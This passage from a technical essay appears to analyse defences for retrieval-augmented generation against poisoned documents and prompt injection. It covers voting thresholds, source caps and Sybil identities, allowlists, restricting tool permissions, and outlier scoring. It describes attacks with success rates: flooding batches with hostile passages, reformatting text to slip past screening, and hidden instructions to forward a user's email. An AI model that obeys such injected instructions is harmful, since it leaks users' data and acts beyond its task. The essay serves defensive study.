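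All three defences therefore still assume a limit on the attacker, and that assumption is harder to satisfy than an honest majority in the batch. Xiang and colleagues require useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones. ReliabilityRAG's proofs allow a fifth or just under half of the relevant documents to be malicious. Chen and colleagues attribute their defence's failures to batches where honest evidence was not the dominant group. When Kim and colleagues planted two malicious passages for every honest one, attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 76% of the time.

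The votes also have to be independent, because adding models doesn't help when the same evidence misleads them all. In *TriShieldRAG*, three models from different companies vote on the answer, but all three read the same documents. Its designers expected the defence to hold until half of the documents were hostile, but the limits they measured on three collections were 21%, 25% and 56%. Agreement between the models reached 0.96 while the attack succeeded almost every time.

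These methods favour agreement among documents, whereas clustering defences such as GuardRAG treat a tight group of similar documents as suspect. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may delete honest documents for agreeing with each other. An operator who runs GuardRAG before a vote could remove the majority that the vote depends on.

### Counting sources instead of documents

One attacker can publish six pages on one website. If the operator allows each source only one document per batch, the site loses five of its six places to the next results in the ranking. The breakdown point is then measured in sources rather than documents. To hold half of a batch of ten, an attacker needs five sources if the cap is one document per source, three if it is two, and one if it is five.

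Capping each source's influence on the answer helps only if sources are hard to create. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant in a network can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources and coordination. Website addresses and email accounts are easy to get, so a cap on either makes an attack harder but doesn't limit its size. On a company wiki where the employer issues every account, the employer acts as the central authority, and an attacker needs five employees or five stolen passwords to have five identities.

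The operator also has to decide what counts as a source. Treating a whole website as one source would allow only one Wikipedia article, even when four are relevant. Treating each user account as a source would again let an attacker fill many places with easily created accounts. Caps also miss copying between sources, since ten newspapers that print the same agency report are counted as ten independent sources.

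An allowlist goes further and admits only sources that the operator has approved. The operator's approval is the kind of outside knowledge that can lift the one-half limit, because an attacker can't join the list by publishing more pages. But approved sources tend to cover popular subjects, so obscure questions, on which flooding is easiest, may get no documents at all. An approved site can still carry hostile text if it publishes comments or reviews by strangers.

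A compromise is to let unlisted documents add detail to the answer without counting as votes for it. If the listed sources don't answer the question, the system can label its answer as based on unverified pages. This is more useful than llmshieldr's capped penalty for unlisted sources.

### When one success is enough

The defenses described so far protect the text of the answer, where nine unpoisoned documents can outvote a false claim. An injected instruction may do harm without winning the vote. If the model can send email, a single model call that obeys the instruction can send the message before the software counts the votes.

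Published results on "prompt injection" can obscure the difference between injections that change the answer and injections that make the model do something else. The injections in the RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and RADAR tests all told the model to give a particular wrong answer, so they affected the vote in the same way as false claims. Shen and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a successful injection must produce an answer that contradicts the honest ones. But if an injection tells the model to forward a file and still answer correctly, the answer won't contradict the honest ones. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which also aggregates documents with a provable bound, states that it mainly targets poisoned texts rather than prompt injection.

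Repeated attempts increase the risk that a hostile document will trigger an action. If each one has a 1% chance of doing so and the attempts are independent, 100 documents have a 63% chance of triggering the action at least once. By contrast, one hostile document in each of 100 separate batches would hardly affect a vote.

The remedy is to limit what the model can do while it reads. The separate calls need no tools, since they only return an answer. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) also restricts what each part of the system may read. One model turns documents into structured claims, and the model that writes the answer receives only the verified claims. This removes the persuasive wording that many attacks depend on. The first model still reads the raw document, so an operator would have to withhold tools from it too.

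The software can set an assistant's permissions based on the user's request, before retrieval begins. An assistant that summarises an inbox doesn't need to send anything, so the software can switch sending off for that task. A hidden instruction to forward a month of messages could then at most spoil the summary. For tasks that require sending, such as replying to invitations, the software can restrict replies to people who wrote first, or ask the user to confirm each message. Confirmation loses its value if the user has to click fifty times a day, so it should cover only actions that are hard to undo.

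### Where the outlier score fits

In a system with these limits, the median/MAD score is still modestly useful. It takes almost no compute and can help a reviewer find crude attacks, floods in progress and broken documents.

The outlier filter shouldn't delete documents before the vote. In the earlier batch of eight, it removed three of the five honest pages and none of the attacker's three. The honest pages would have won the vote five to three without the filter, but they lose three to two with it.

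A low score also shouldn't let a document skip the contradiction check or carry more weight in the vote, because an attacker could then gain by matching the features of ordinary documents. *TriShieldRAG* tests a defence whose later layers rely on an early screen. Against the standard PoisonedRAG texts, the defence's three layers cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. When the attacker changed only the formatting, all 500 tested documents passed the first layer with a suspicion score of zero. Attacks on the full system then succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 56% without any defence.

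Each log entry should include the context a reviewer needs to interpret the score. It should record the batch size, because a score of 2.7 is routine in a batch of three but notable in a batch of 50. It should also record the median and the MAD. A MAD of zero means the program's fallback rule produced the score, and a sudden rise in either value may be the only visible trace of a flood. The share of documents from each source shows whether one publisher supplied most of the batch.

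Reviewers at a busy service won't read every false alarm, so they could start with flagged batches in which the vote was close or one source supplied several of the documents. They could also check a small random sample of unflagged batches, since an attack that closely matches legitimate text will appear only there.
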